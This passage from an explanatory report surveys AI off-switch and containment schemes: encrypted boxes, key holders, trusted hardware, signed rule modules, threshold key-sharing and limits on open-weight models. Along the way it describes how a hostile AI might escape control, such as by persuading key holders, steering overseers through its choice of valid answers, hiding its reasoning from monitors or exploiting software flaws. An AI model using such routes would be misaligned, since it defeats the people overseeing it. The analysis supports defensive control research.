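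1. The operators encrypt the AI's program, and a computer runs it using only the public key.
2. The AI writes an answer, which is also encrypted.
3. After a set time the operators destroy the AI, and the computer applies a fixed test to the answer, still under encryption.
4. The operators decrypt a single bit, which tells them whether the answer passed.
5. If it failed, they decrypt nothing else. If it passed, they can use the answer.

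In Christiano's main example, the answer is the program of a second AI, and the test checks a proof that this second AI is friendly to people. The operators then run the second AI under encryption too and decrypt only its output.

The argument for the box's security starts by supposing that the encrypted AI could affect its surroundings in a detectable way. An observer without the private key could then tell a computer running the AI from one running a harmless encrypted program, which the encryption is supposed to make impossible. So if the encryption holds, heat and radiation from the computer would carry no usable information about the AI. Guillotine, the isolation design with six levels, offers no comparable proof.

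The argument covers only the time the AI spends in the box. A developer who trains a model in the ordinary way has already run it unencrypted many times. The box also depends on several assumptions:

- someone can write an automatic test that a hostile superintelligence cannot fool;
- the mathematical problem behind the encryption is too hard for the AI to solve;
- the private key stays out of the AI's reach, including any traces that leak when a computer uses it;
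- the AI gains little influence by choosing among the answers that would pass;
- the operators can afford the computing cost.

The assumption about the test is the most doubtful. One commenter on Christiano's post thought it very unlikely that people would ever be able to verify an AI designed by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a safe one themselves. A reply accepted that the test was the weak point, not the quarantine. Another argued that the hostile AI could supply the proof, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. That would still require a formal definition of friendliness, which nobody has written.

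The box looks more useful for narrower questions. Software can already check formal mathematical proofs, so operators could ask the AI to prove a theorem, check the proof under encryption and decrypt only the result of the check. If the proof passed, they would know the theorem was true without having read the AI's proof. If they also read the proof, the AI could influence them by choosing which of many valid proofs to write. A choice among a million acceptable answers conveys about 20 bits of information, and a long proof could convey far more.

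Most of the work people want from AI has no such test. A computer program can pass every automated check and still contain a deliberate flaw, and no software can confirm that a new drug is safe.

### Trask's human key holder

Andrew Trask, who blogs as iamtrask (2017), published a tutorial in which he encrypts a neural network's weights and trains it on unencrypted data. The network's predictions come out encrypted, and the person who holds the private key decides whether to decrypt single predictions or unlock the whole network. Trask considers decrypting single predictions safer. He argues that this control creates a "valuable power imbalance between a user and a superintelligence".

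His two demonstrations use tiny networks, one that learns a simple logical rule about two inputs and one that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. This kind of encryption allows only addition and multiplication, so he approximates the network's more complicated functions using those operations. He also uses an encryption scheme that he chose because it is easy to explain, though he acknowledges it may be less secure than the alternatives.

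Trask also claims that the outside world would be encrypted from the AI's point of view. This seems inconsistent with his examples, in which the network learns from unencrypted film reviews. An AI trained this way could learn a great deal about the world, but nobody could read its output unless the key holder decrypted it.

An encrypted copy of the weights is useless without the private key, so destroying the key would act as an off-switch for every encrypted copy at once, including stolen ones, without anyone having to find them. This is a major advantage, since few other measures can disable copies in unknown places. But a single unencrypted copy would defeat the off-switch, and Trask suggests that developers might decrypt a network after training to make it run better.

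The obvious weak point is the key holder. In *Building Safe A.I*, a discussion of the tutorial on the forum LessWrong, one participant objected that a superintelligence could probably persuade that person to release it. Another replied that the scheme might work for an AI with very poor social skills. Splitting the key would help, because the AI would have to persuade several people. But the key holders would still have to read the AI's answers to decide whether they are safe, and each answer would give the AI a chance to influence them. In Christiano's box, by contrast, nobody reads anything until it has passed the test.

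Trask's arrangement would be especially awkward for AI agents. An agent may search the web or run a command thousands of times a day, and someone would have to decrypt each action before it could take effect. No person could review them all, so the operators would probably let software use the key automatically, and then the encryption would do little to restrain the agent.

Encryption also hides the AI's workings from the people supervising it. A monitor like OpenAI's, which reads agents' written reasoning, would receive only random-looking numbers. A participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that the usual worry is an AI pursuing the wrong goal, and that being unable to tell what its outputs do doesn't help with that.

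Christiano's design suggests a partial answer, which is to run the monitor under encryption too and decrypt only its alarm. Staff would still have to decrypt the suspicious material to find out what triggered the alarm. They would also rely on a monitor they could not easily check while it ran.

### What encrypted inference costs

Researchers have made rapid progress on running language models under homomorphic encryption, mainly to protect users' privacy. Their systems encrypt the user's prompt but leave the model's weights readable to the company running it. Most of these researchers have tested Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024.

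Reading the prompt (the prefill phase) is the faster part. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports about six minutes for a prompt of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to a minute and a half on one GPU of the same type, and to 22 seconds on eight GPUs of another type. None of these times includes writing an answer.

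Writing is slower because each token depends on the one before. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) estimate that each token takes 1.61 minutes, based on adding up their timings for the model's separate parts. Their system does not choose the next token under encryption. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) encrypted the whole process of generating tokens, including choosing each one, but ran it only on much smaller models. The largest was GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019.

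| Study | Model and hardware | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, one H100 | Read 128 tokens | 366 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, one H100 | Read 128 tokens | 94.5 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, eight RTX PRO 6000s | Read 128 tokens | 21.6 s |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, one A100 | Write one token | 97 s (estimate) |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small, one H100 | Write one token | 544 s |
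| Kanpak and Unat | Llama-3-8B, one H100 | Write one token | At least 1,569 s (calculated) |

Kanpak and Unat's work is the closest to what Christiano's box would need, because their system chooses each token under encryption. If people had to decrypt each token to choose the next one, they would read the AI's answer before it had passed the test. Encrypting the choice adds only about 2 percent to Kanpak and Unat's server time, so most of the gap between their Llama figure and Yu's must have other causes, such as how each system arranges the data.

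Most of the delay comes from bootstrapping. Each bootstrap takes about 0.37 seconds on an H100. One GPT-2 token needs 1,072 of them, which accounts for roughly 395 of the 544 seconds. Before Kanpak and Unat optimised the process, a token needed 11,751 bootstraps and took 4,715 seconds. They also had to fix the length of the answer in advance, because the server cannot detect when the model has finished.

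To write a token without encryption, a GPU has to read all the model's weights from its memory. At two bytes per weight, Llama-3-8B takes up about 16 gigabytes, which an A100 can read in about 8 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues' 97 seconds per token is roughly 12,000 times as long, so a job that takes an unencrypted AI one hour would take about 500 days under encryption.

Christiano's box would need even more computation, because it also encrypts the AI's program, which for a modern model means its weights. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) notes that multiplying two encrypted values takes substantially more computation than the other basic operations. Nearly all multiplications in the box would be of this kind, whereas most in the privacy systems combine an encrypted value with a readable weight.

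Running AI under encryption is quickly getting faster. On one A100 GPU, a system by You and colleagues ran BERT, an older language model, 24.5 times faster than the time reported for a leading 2025 system. A few more improvements of that size would make encrypted AI much more practical. For now, a government might conceivably pay to run one very important question with a checkable answer, but no company could run a commercial assistant this way.

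### Encrypted weights on approved hardware

A much cheaper approach is to encrypt the weights while they are stored or in transit, and decrypt them only inside approved chips. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A developer could use one as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with ordinary encryption and keeps the key on its own server.
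2. When a customer's machine starts, its chip measures the software it has loaded and signs a report with a private key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The developer's server checks the signature, and checks that both the chip and the software are on an approved list.
4. If they are, the server sends the key in a form that only the protected environment can read.
5. The chip decrypts the weights and runs the model on ordinary numbers.

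The slowdown is typically a few percent because the arithmetic itself isn't encrypted. Supervision also remains possible, because the developer could approve only software that includes a monitor, and the chip's report would show whether a customer had removed the monitor.

This off-switch resembles a chip licence for one model. If the developer stops releasing the key, the model can't start on any new machine, and stolen copies of the encrypted file are useless. A machine that already has the key can keep running the model until it restarts, unless the approved software includes a dead-man's switch.

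This protection is much weaker than that of homomorphic encryption, because the machine holds both the key and the readable weights. Anyone who breaks into the protected environment can copy them. Academic researchers have extracted secrets from several manufacturers' products, often with physical access to the computer. As with firmware licences, the H100's protections are weak against an owner who can tamper with the chip. The approach is therefore better suited to a cloud company that the developer broadly trusts than to a hostile government with a laboratory.

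A trusted execution environment also does not contain the AI's behaviour. It protects the weights from theft, but the model's answers and actions still leave the machine in readable form. An agent running inside one could break into other companies' systems if it had network access.

### Governable AI

Another proposal uses cryptography to control what an AI can do, but leaves its thinking and output readable. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a small, simple program called a rule enforcement module between the AI and the machinery it controls. In a self-driving car, the AI could send steering commands only to this module, which would run on a separate computer. The module would check each command against written rules and replace an unsafe one with a safe alternative, such as the largest steering angle allowed at the car's current speed.

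Digital signatures protect the module and its rules from tampering. A security chip checks at startup that the operating system and the module carry valid signatures, and the module checks the signature on the rules before loading them. Officials would sign new rules on computers that stay offline and are switched off between uses.

Wang and colleagues claim that this protection holds even against an AI with infinite intelligence. In their example, every person on Earth uses a 128-core computer to guess a 256-bit key, and finding it would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years. A more intelligent attacker cannot speed up pure guessing, so the claim is right to that extent.

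But an intelligent attacker would look for a better method than guessing. The signature methods that Wang and colleagues suggest include RSA and elliptic-curve systems, which are secure only if certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Nobody has proved that they are, and a large enough quantum computer could solve them. Designers can choose signatures meant to resist quantum computers, but those also depend on unproved assumptions. If a fast solution to the underlying problems exists, a superintelligence might well be the first to find it, though no amount of intelligence would help if there is none. Christiano's box is likewise secure only if the problems its encryption relies on have no fast solution.

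Cryptography also can't show that the protected software is free of bugs. A valid signature proves that the operating system is the one its makers approved, but an approved system may still contain a flaw that an attacker can exploit after startup. Wang and colleagues try to limit this risk by keeping the module simple enough to test exhaustively. The operating system beneath it is much larger, and they rely mainly on startup checks to protect it. That is a serious gap in a design meant to withstand an attacker who knows every vulnerability.

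Their formal proof assumes that people can write rules under which every corrected command is acceptable in every situation. It then shows that, if the signatures work and the software is correct, the module will apply those rules, so every command that reaches the machinery is acceptable. The cryptography establishes that the rules in force are the ones people signed, not that those rules are safe. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the quality of the rules as a matter for governance experts.

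The main experiment tested whether GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, could find a path across a map while avoiding blocked squares. For each map size, the model attempted ten random maps ten times each.

| Map size | Success without the module | Success with the module |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 | 10% | 100% |

When the model chose a blocked square, the module reported the error and let the model try again. This shows that a reliable checker can make an unreliable planner much more useful. The result is not evidence about a hostile superintelligence, because the model was not trying to defeat the module and the rule was very easy to state. In separate tests, the prototype refused to load an altered module or altered rules, and stopped another program from sending commands directly to the machinery.

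The design probably works best for machines with a small set of commands and clear physical limits, such as cars or industrial valves. It is poorly suited to a general assistant, because nobody can write rules that separate every harmful paragraph or piece of code from every harmless one. Even in a car, a series of individually acceptable commands could take a passenger somewhere dangerous.

The guarantee also excludes attacks on hardware and manipulation of people. If an AI persuaded the right officials to sign a bad rule, the signature would still be valid. The module also doesn't protect machines that lack one. An AI that couldn't misuse the car it was driving could still attack a hospital over the network if its own computer were connected.

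## Dividing the power to stop AI among several parties

Chip licences, encrypted weights and signed safety rules all rely on private keys, so whoever holds the keys controls the AI. Giving them to one person or office is risky. The holder could misread an emergency, lose the keys, or be influenced or threatened by a company or government. The holder could also abuse the power, for example by stopping a competitor's systems while leaving an ally's running. A legal switch has the same weakness when one official controls it, as one cabinet secretary would under the AI Kill Switch Act.

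Extra copies of a key protect against loss but give thieves more places to steal it from. Threshold control largely avoids this by requiring at least m of n key holders to act together. Petrie recommends it for the keys that would sign chip licences, so that stealing from one party would not be enough to unlock the chips.

### Splitting a key into shares

Physical locks are an impractical way to divide control among several people. If eleven scientists want a cabinet that any six of them, but no fewer, can open, they need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) gives this example and then describes a mathematical method that needs only one number per person.

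Suppose the secret is 5, and any three of five people should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random formula that equals 5 when x is 0, such as 5 + 3x + 2x², and gives each person its value at a different point.

| Holder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 10 | 19 | 32 | 49 | 70 |

The first three holders can work backwards from their shares, which rise by 9 and then by 13. In a formula of this type, each rise is larger than the last by a fixed amount, here 4, so the rise before the 9 must have been 5 and the value at zero is 10 − 5 = 5. Any other three holders can do the same with a little more algebra. Two holders can't, because for every possible secret there is a formula of this type that passes through their two points. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only remainders after dividing by a prime, which makes every possible secret equally likely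 to someone with too few shares.

With a three-of-five key, the holders can still recover the secret after any two shares are destroyed, and a thief who has copied two of the others cannot. The holders can also replace all the shares without changing the secret, so a thief can't combine one share stolen before the replacement with two stolen after it. Important holders can have extra shares. In Shamir's example, a company president can sign a cheque alone, while ordinary executives can sign only in groups of three.

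The computer that combines the shares briefly holds the whole key, which makes it a target. Designers can avoid this by giving each holder a separate private key and having the chip count valid signatures, so nobody has to assemble a complete key.

### How many should have to agree?

Suppose a system keeps running only if enough of its five key holders sign, and each holder is independently unavailable with probability 0.1. If all five must sign, the chance of an unwanted stop is

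1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

If three signatures are enough, the system stops only when at least three holders are missing:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009.

The opposite danger is that holders who have been bribed, threatened or deceived sign when the system ought to stop. If each holder has a 0.1 probability of being corrupted in this way, and the honest ones refuse to sign, the chances of this are as follows.

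| Signatures required | Unwanted stop | Wrongful continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

A single holder with the same weaknesses would make each error 10 percent of the time, so each is about one-twelfth as likely under the three-of-five rule. If wrongly continuing would be much worse than wrongly stopping, a four-of-five rule may be better.

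These figures are for one round of signing. If the parties signed weekly and absences were independent from week to week, the three-of-five rule would still have about a 36 percent chance of causing at least one unwanted stop in a year. Real institutions would have deputies and would miss far fewer than one signature in ten, but they would still need to be very reliable.

The table's figures also hold only if the holders fail independently. Suppose each is still corrupted 10 percent of the time, but half of that comes from a shared cause that corrupts all five at once, such as an AI that deceives everyone with the same false evidence. The chance of wrongful continuation under the three-of-five rule then rises from 0.9 to 5.1 percent. Requiring all five signatures reduces it only to 5.0 percent, compared with 0.001 percent if the holders failed independently. Adding holders barely helps against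 a shared cause, so it is more useful to choose holders with different governments, employers and sources of information.

### What has gone wrong with shared keys

Even experts can require too many key holders to act together. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main academic body for cryptographers, ran an online election in which three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result. Decryption required all three parts, so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee lost his part, and the association had to void the election, as Schneier (2025) reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. It decided to repeat the vote with a rule requiring only two of the three parts, which protects against another lost key but allows two trustees to collude.

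The internet's domain name system is a longer-running example. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates it, protects its master key with threshold control. About four times a year, trusted representatives from around the world meet ICANN staff at a secure site and use the key to produce three months of signatures. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) reports that in ten years the staff had solved every problem on the day it arose, but that two failures then came within three months.

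In February 2020 a safe would not open, apparently because its lock had failed. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, and the ceremony took place four days late. Staff worried that the representatives would have to fly home before the work was finished. Even when enough key holders are available, they cannot act if the equipment they all depend on is broken.

Then the pandemic stopped the representatives from travelling. Spreading them around the world had made collusion harder, but Davies calls this dispersal "basically your worst enemy when recovering from this kind of threat". Four of the seven representatives sent their credentials to stand-ins in Los Angeles. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that the stand-ins were ICANN staff, and that ICANN would produce nine months of signatures instead of three so that nobody had to meet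 again that year.

The ceremony succeeded, and the public could watch it online. But the fix gave one organisation's employees in one city credentials that were meant to be spread across the world. It also tripled the period covered by a single decision, to nine months. This was a sensible compromise for domain names, but nine months of advance permission would remove most of the protection an AI off-switch provides. A crisis serious enough to scatter the key holders might also be when people most needed the switch.

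ICANN had also designed its sites so that staff could use the key in a disaster without the usual minimum number of representatives. This override prevents permanent loss of access to the key, but an attacker could try to exploit it instead of meeting the official threshold.

### Custodians for an encrypted AI

The LessWrong post *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* applies threshold control to an AI that runs under homomorphic encryption. Each custodian would hold a share of the key, and m of the n shares would be needed to send the AI a readable message or to read its reply. Indistinguishability obfuscation would hide the contents of the program that combines the shares, so nobody would ever see the complete key.

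The post specifies only that the custodians should be diverse and secret. They would watch the AI's inputs and outputs for bad behaviour. If enough of them saw it, they would destroy their shares, and the AI could no longer understand the outside world or communicate with it. Under a three-of-five rule, this would take three custodians, because if only two destroyed their shares, the other three could carry on without them.

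Destroying the shares is also more drastic than necessary. Every exchange requires a quorum, so custodians could pause the AI by declining to take part and resume if the alarm proved false. Destruction is useful mainly because it stops custodians from reversing their decision later under pressure. But as Shamir notes about executives who leave a company, a share is gone only when its holder can't recover it, and nobody else can easily check that.

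One critic pointed out that the custodians, like Trask's key holder, would be the weakest link, and the post's author agreed. Another argued that a physical switch for the server room, with keys for several people, would work nearly as well. The author answered that encryption, unlike a physical switch, also protects against stolen weights, and that people could use both. That is a real advantage, but it comes from the encryption, while splitting the key only ensures that no single custodian can release the AI.

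Keeping the custodians' identities secret would make them harder to threaten or bribe. But the public could not hold them to account, and outsiders might not notice if several had died or started working for the same government.

The post describes no prototype. Its author accepts that the overhead of encrypted computation would make the system uncompetitive and sending every question and answer through the custodians would create a bottleneck.

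### Weekly signatures for the world's AI chips

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested a much broader switch in *d/acc* (2025). He would first try making people legally liable for the harm their AI causes. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, to give humanity time to prepare for more powerful AI.

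Under Buterin's proposal, every industrial-scale AI machine would contain a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies, which he doesn't name. At least one of them would need to have no military affiliation. The machines would stop if any of the three refused to sign.

The same signatures would work on every machine, so the bodies could not authorise one machine without authorising all the others. Buterin sees this as the main advantage over a legal shutdown, which governments could gradually weaken with exemptions for their armed forces. It should also make the scheme more acceptable to rival states, since no country could use it to switch off only its enemies' machines.

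Because a common signature would treat every chip the same, the three bodies couldn't exempt a hospital, or stop one dangerous system while leaving the rest alone. Their only option would be to stop all the chips, which would be so disruptive that they would probably hesitate to do it without overwhelming evidence. Petrie's design stops owners from reusing old licences by including a random number from each chip in the signature. A common signature can't do this, so the chips would need some other reliable way to tell that a signature was new.

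Buterin's argument that merely having the switch would do developers little harm until a crisis came seems too optimistic. If each of the three bodies independently failed to sign just one week in a thousand, there would be about a 14 percent chance of at least one accidental worldwide stop in a year. Any one body could also threaten to withhold its signature to win concessions, perhaps on an unrelated matter. Requiring only two of the three signatures would nearly eliminate both problems, but two captured bodies could then keep the machines running over the third's objections.

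Nobody has built the scheme. Buterin acknowledges that it has flaws and would only be a stopgap, because he thinks what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

### A pause button for compute

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily prevent anyone from training an AI with more than an agreed amount of computation. The button would combine limits built into chips, a global registry of who makes and owns them, and government controls on their production and export.

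The part closest to a switch is a chip licence like those in Petrie's designs, which the issuing authority could refuse to renew if someone had moved the chip to a prohibited country or if the risks had grown. Model locking, a separate mechanism, would encrypt a model's weights during training so that nobody could use them outside approved environments without permission.

Al Ramiah and colleagues leave open who would hold the keys. They suggest a national regulator or a treaty body for chip licences, and for locked models they add a consortium of safety evaluators as a third option. The choice matters because a national regulator would again be a single holder, with the dangers that brings. They mention a more advanced version of model locking in which several parties must jointly approve a release, but they don't settle on a voting rule. If those parties disagreed, the model would presumably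 stay locked. The laboratory that trained it could still misuse it internally.

No such system exists, although some of its parts do, including export controls and the identity checks that banks perform on customers. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that firmware licensing could be ready within a year but would offer little resistance to tampering, and that model locking would take one to five years. They acknowledge that the plan depends on political will and international cooperation that may not appear.

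The plan's focus on training is a bigger limitation in late 2026 than when it was written. Barnett and colleagues point out that once developers have trained dangerous systems, governments need to restrict inference, and controls on training become less relevant. The models that broke into other companies' systems this summer were already trained. A pause button would not have stopped them, though it might delay more capable successors.

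### Trust, speed and responsibility

Distributed control is most valuable between rivals such as China and the United States, since neither is likely to accept a switch that only the other controls. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, proposed AI chips that need an operating licence, according to Axios. The group concluded that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in every cutting-edge chip. Requiring signatures from both sides would give each a reason to take part, because neither could authorise dangerous work alone.

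Dividing this power could also reduce the risk of tyranny. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a coordinated off-switch seems to carry less risk of authoritarian control than other ways to halt AI development worldwide, though some of those alternatives are very coercive. The paper also calls for the ability to maintain a halt for years, and accepts that this may take more monitoring than other technologies have needed. Splitting the keys limits who can stop the chips, but those doing the monitoring could still learn just as much about everyone who uses them.

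Past treaties give some evidence that countries can cooperate. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that 193 countries have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that inspectors have verified the destruction of virtually all declared stockpiles. The record is weaker where a powerful or determined state refuses to comply. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls, works by consensus and has no inspectors, and China is not a member. AI is probably harder to control than chemical weapons, because it is far more useful to the countries that would have to give it up.

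Shared decisions are also slow. ICANN starts planning each signing ceremony six months ahead, whereas OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to respond to an alarm about an agent. A committee of governments might reasonably decide whether a class of AI systems should keep running next month, but it can't be the first line of defence against a break-in. Guillotine requires fewer administrators to tighten the isolation than to loosen it, which is a sensible compromise because a minority can act quickly and a larger group can reverse a mistake.

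Shamir warned that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group. With an AI kill switch, the effect of deadlock depends on what the holders must agree to. If they must agree to stop the system, deadlock leaves it running, which favours whoever profits from the delay. If they must agree to keep it running, deadlock shuts it down, so every dissatisfied member has leverage over the rest. The second rule is safer while little depends on the AI. Once hospitals and banks need it, the holders will be under great pressure to approve its continued operation, regardless of what they believe about the risk.

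Dividing the decision can also leave nobody feeling responsible for it. Nearly every week would pass without an emergency, so busy institutions would be tempted to automate their signatures. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that licence renewals could be automatic under normal conditions. But an office that signs automatically no longer checks anything. If two of five holders always sign, and each of the others is corrupted with probability 0.1, the chance of wrongful continuation under the three-of-five rule rises from 0.9 percent to 27 percent. Someone would then have to notice the danger and stop the signatures, and a dead-man's switch is supposed to remove that need.

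Regular practice might keep the holders attentive. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, proposes switches for companies, governments and world leaders, with a test every six months that shuts down all advanced AI services for five minutes. It takes the idea of regular tests from the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which operators test every hour. Such a drill would quickly expose missing keys and officials who didn't know their role. It would also show which services can't run for five minutes without AI. But officials who take part in a short, scheduled shutdown might still refuse an indefinite one if the evidence for it is disputed.

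## Open-weight models and distributed training

ControlAI's five-minute drill would stop the AI services that companies run, but not the open-weight models on other people's machines. A downloaded model can run without connecting to a central server, so withdrawing it would mean persuading or forcing every owner of a copy to delete it. Those owners include companies, universities, governments and private individuals in many countries, and nobody has a list of them.

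Users can also adapt a model, rename it and build it into a product that doesn't disclose its origin, as a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) points out. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from the technology industry supporting open models, acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

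According to the committees, users can remove a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. In September, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. The developer rated it about as capable as Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but a US government standards agency separately called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight one so far for cyber work. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore seems to have delayed public access to that level of ability by only about five months.

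Governments and developers can still limit some uses of a released model.

| What they can limit | How | What continues anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Platforms remove the file, and cloud companies refuse to run it | Private copies, and hosts in other countries |
| New versions | The developer keeps them back or changes the licence | Every version already downloaded |
| Large-scale hardware | Export controls, inspections, chip licences | Use on a few GPUs that nobody is tracking |

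Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a ban would work better than critics expect. Most people would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a large company's cloud, and both are subject to American law. This is a good argument about casual users and large commercial services, but a much weaker one about anyone who downloaded the model before the ban. A cloud company may also not recognise a model that a customer has altered and renamed.

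The most effective time to act is before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing weights in tiers, with more openness for models shown to be safe. But if a developer misjudges a model's safety and releases its weights, it cannot undo the release and can only tighten access to later models.

### The House report on Chinese models

The two committees' Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their report on November 20, 2026, after a seven-month investigation of three American companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the main figures. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Each day, one handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese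 models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a model from China's Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

Airbnb and DoorDash have never paid a Chinese model developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American companies use Chinese models. According to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical.

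House chairmen compare Chinese open-weight models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen warn that removing Chinese models once they are established would take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*).

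The committees' own evidence suggests that a single company could replace its models faster. Their foreword mentions months of work to replace adapted models, and DoorDash estimates six months for one deeply embedded model but almost no time for most of its others. Years is a more plausible estimate for the whole economy, because many organisations would first have to find out which models they were running.

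The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to have the government evaluate these models systematically. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in a product and their origins. To give companies an alternative, they want the government to support American open-weight models with federal computing resources and to use those models itself. The Trump administration is considering a milder requirement that companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

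The bill of materials would help containment most, because someone has to find a system before stopping it. American open-weight models would reduce dependence on China, but no one could recall them either.

Supporters of open models had made their case in July, when a complete ban was under discussion. According to Microsoft, the industry letter had more than 270 signatories, including DoorDash and many companies that sell chips or cloud services for running such models. In *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, Constantin (2026) reports that nearly 200 startups warned that a ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that bans also weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, would rather "regulate conduct,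 not code".

These objections apply only partly to the chairs' proposals, which would leave Airbnb free to keep using Qwen for its customers. Regulating conduct is also difficult when nobody knows who is running a model. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker ran a downloaded copy, no AI company could have cut off access to it.

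### Training over the internet

Training an open-weight model has so far usually required a large data centre. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that each chip processes some data, works out small improvements to the weights and shares them with the other chips, several times a second. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights this way, over typical home connections, would take about 5,000 years.

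Distributed training reduces the data that machines exchange. They can work alone for many steps before comparing results, send only the most important changes, and round those changes to fewer digits. Another method splits the model so that each machine handles only some of its layers.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these savings. Each participant worked alone for 30 steps, then sent an update compressed more than 146-fold. Together, the two methods reduce the data sent by a factor of about 4,400, which would cut Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 years to a little over one.

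The table shows some of the largest public runs. The last column uses a common rule of thumb, which multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens and then by six.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Who took part | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved participants, with up to 112 GPUs in 14 groups | 0.6 × 10²³ |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 2.9 × 10²³ |
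| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Open to anyone, though each was expected to have at least eight B200 GPUs | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | Open to anyone; 330 machines over 40 days | 0.3 × 10²³ |

Pluralis-8B is the smallest of these but relied mostly on consumer GPUs. *Agora* (2026), which describes the run, reports that it was 63 percent as efficient as a conventional data-centre run. Distributed training also suits a later stage of training, in which a model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well. More than 800 machines contributed to INTELLECT-2, a 2025 run of this kind.

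These projects are still far from the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest had used about one-thousandth as much computation as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Llama 2 70B, a conventionally trained model that Meta released in 2023.

Epoch AI found that distributed runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, distributed training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that developers of distributed runs can gather enough hardware this decade. The two 2026 runs in the table support that doubt, since neither exceeds the range Epoch AI gave for earlier projects.

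### Why it weakens controls on data centres

Large companies are also interested in spreading training over several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Such a run would still be easy to find, because each site would use nearly as much power as a large power station produces. Governments would have more difficulty with what *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls community-driven training, which has no central point of control.

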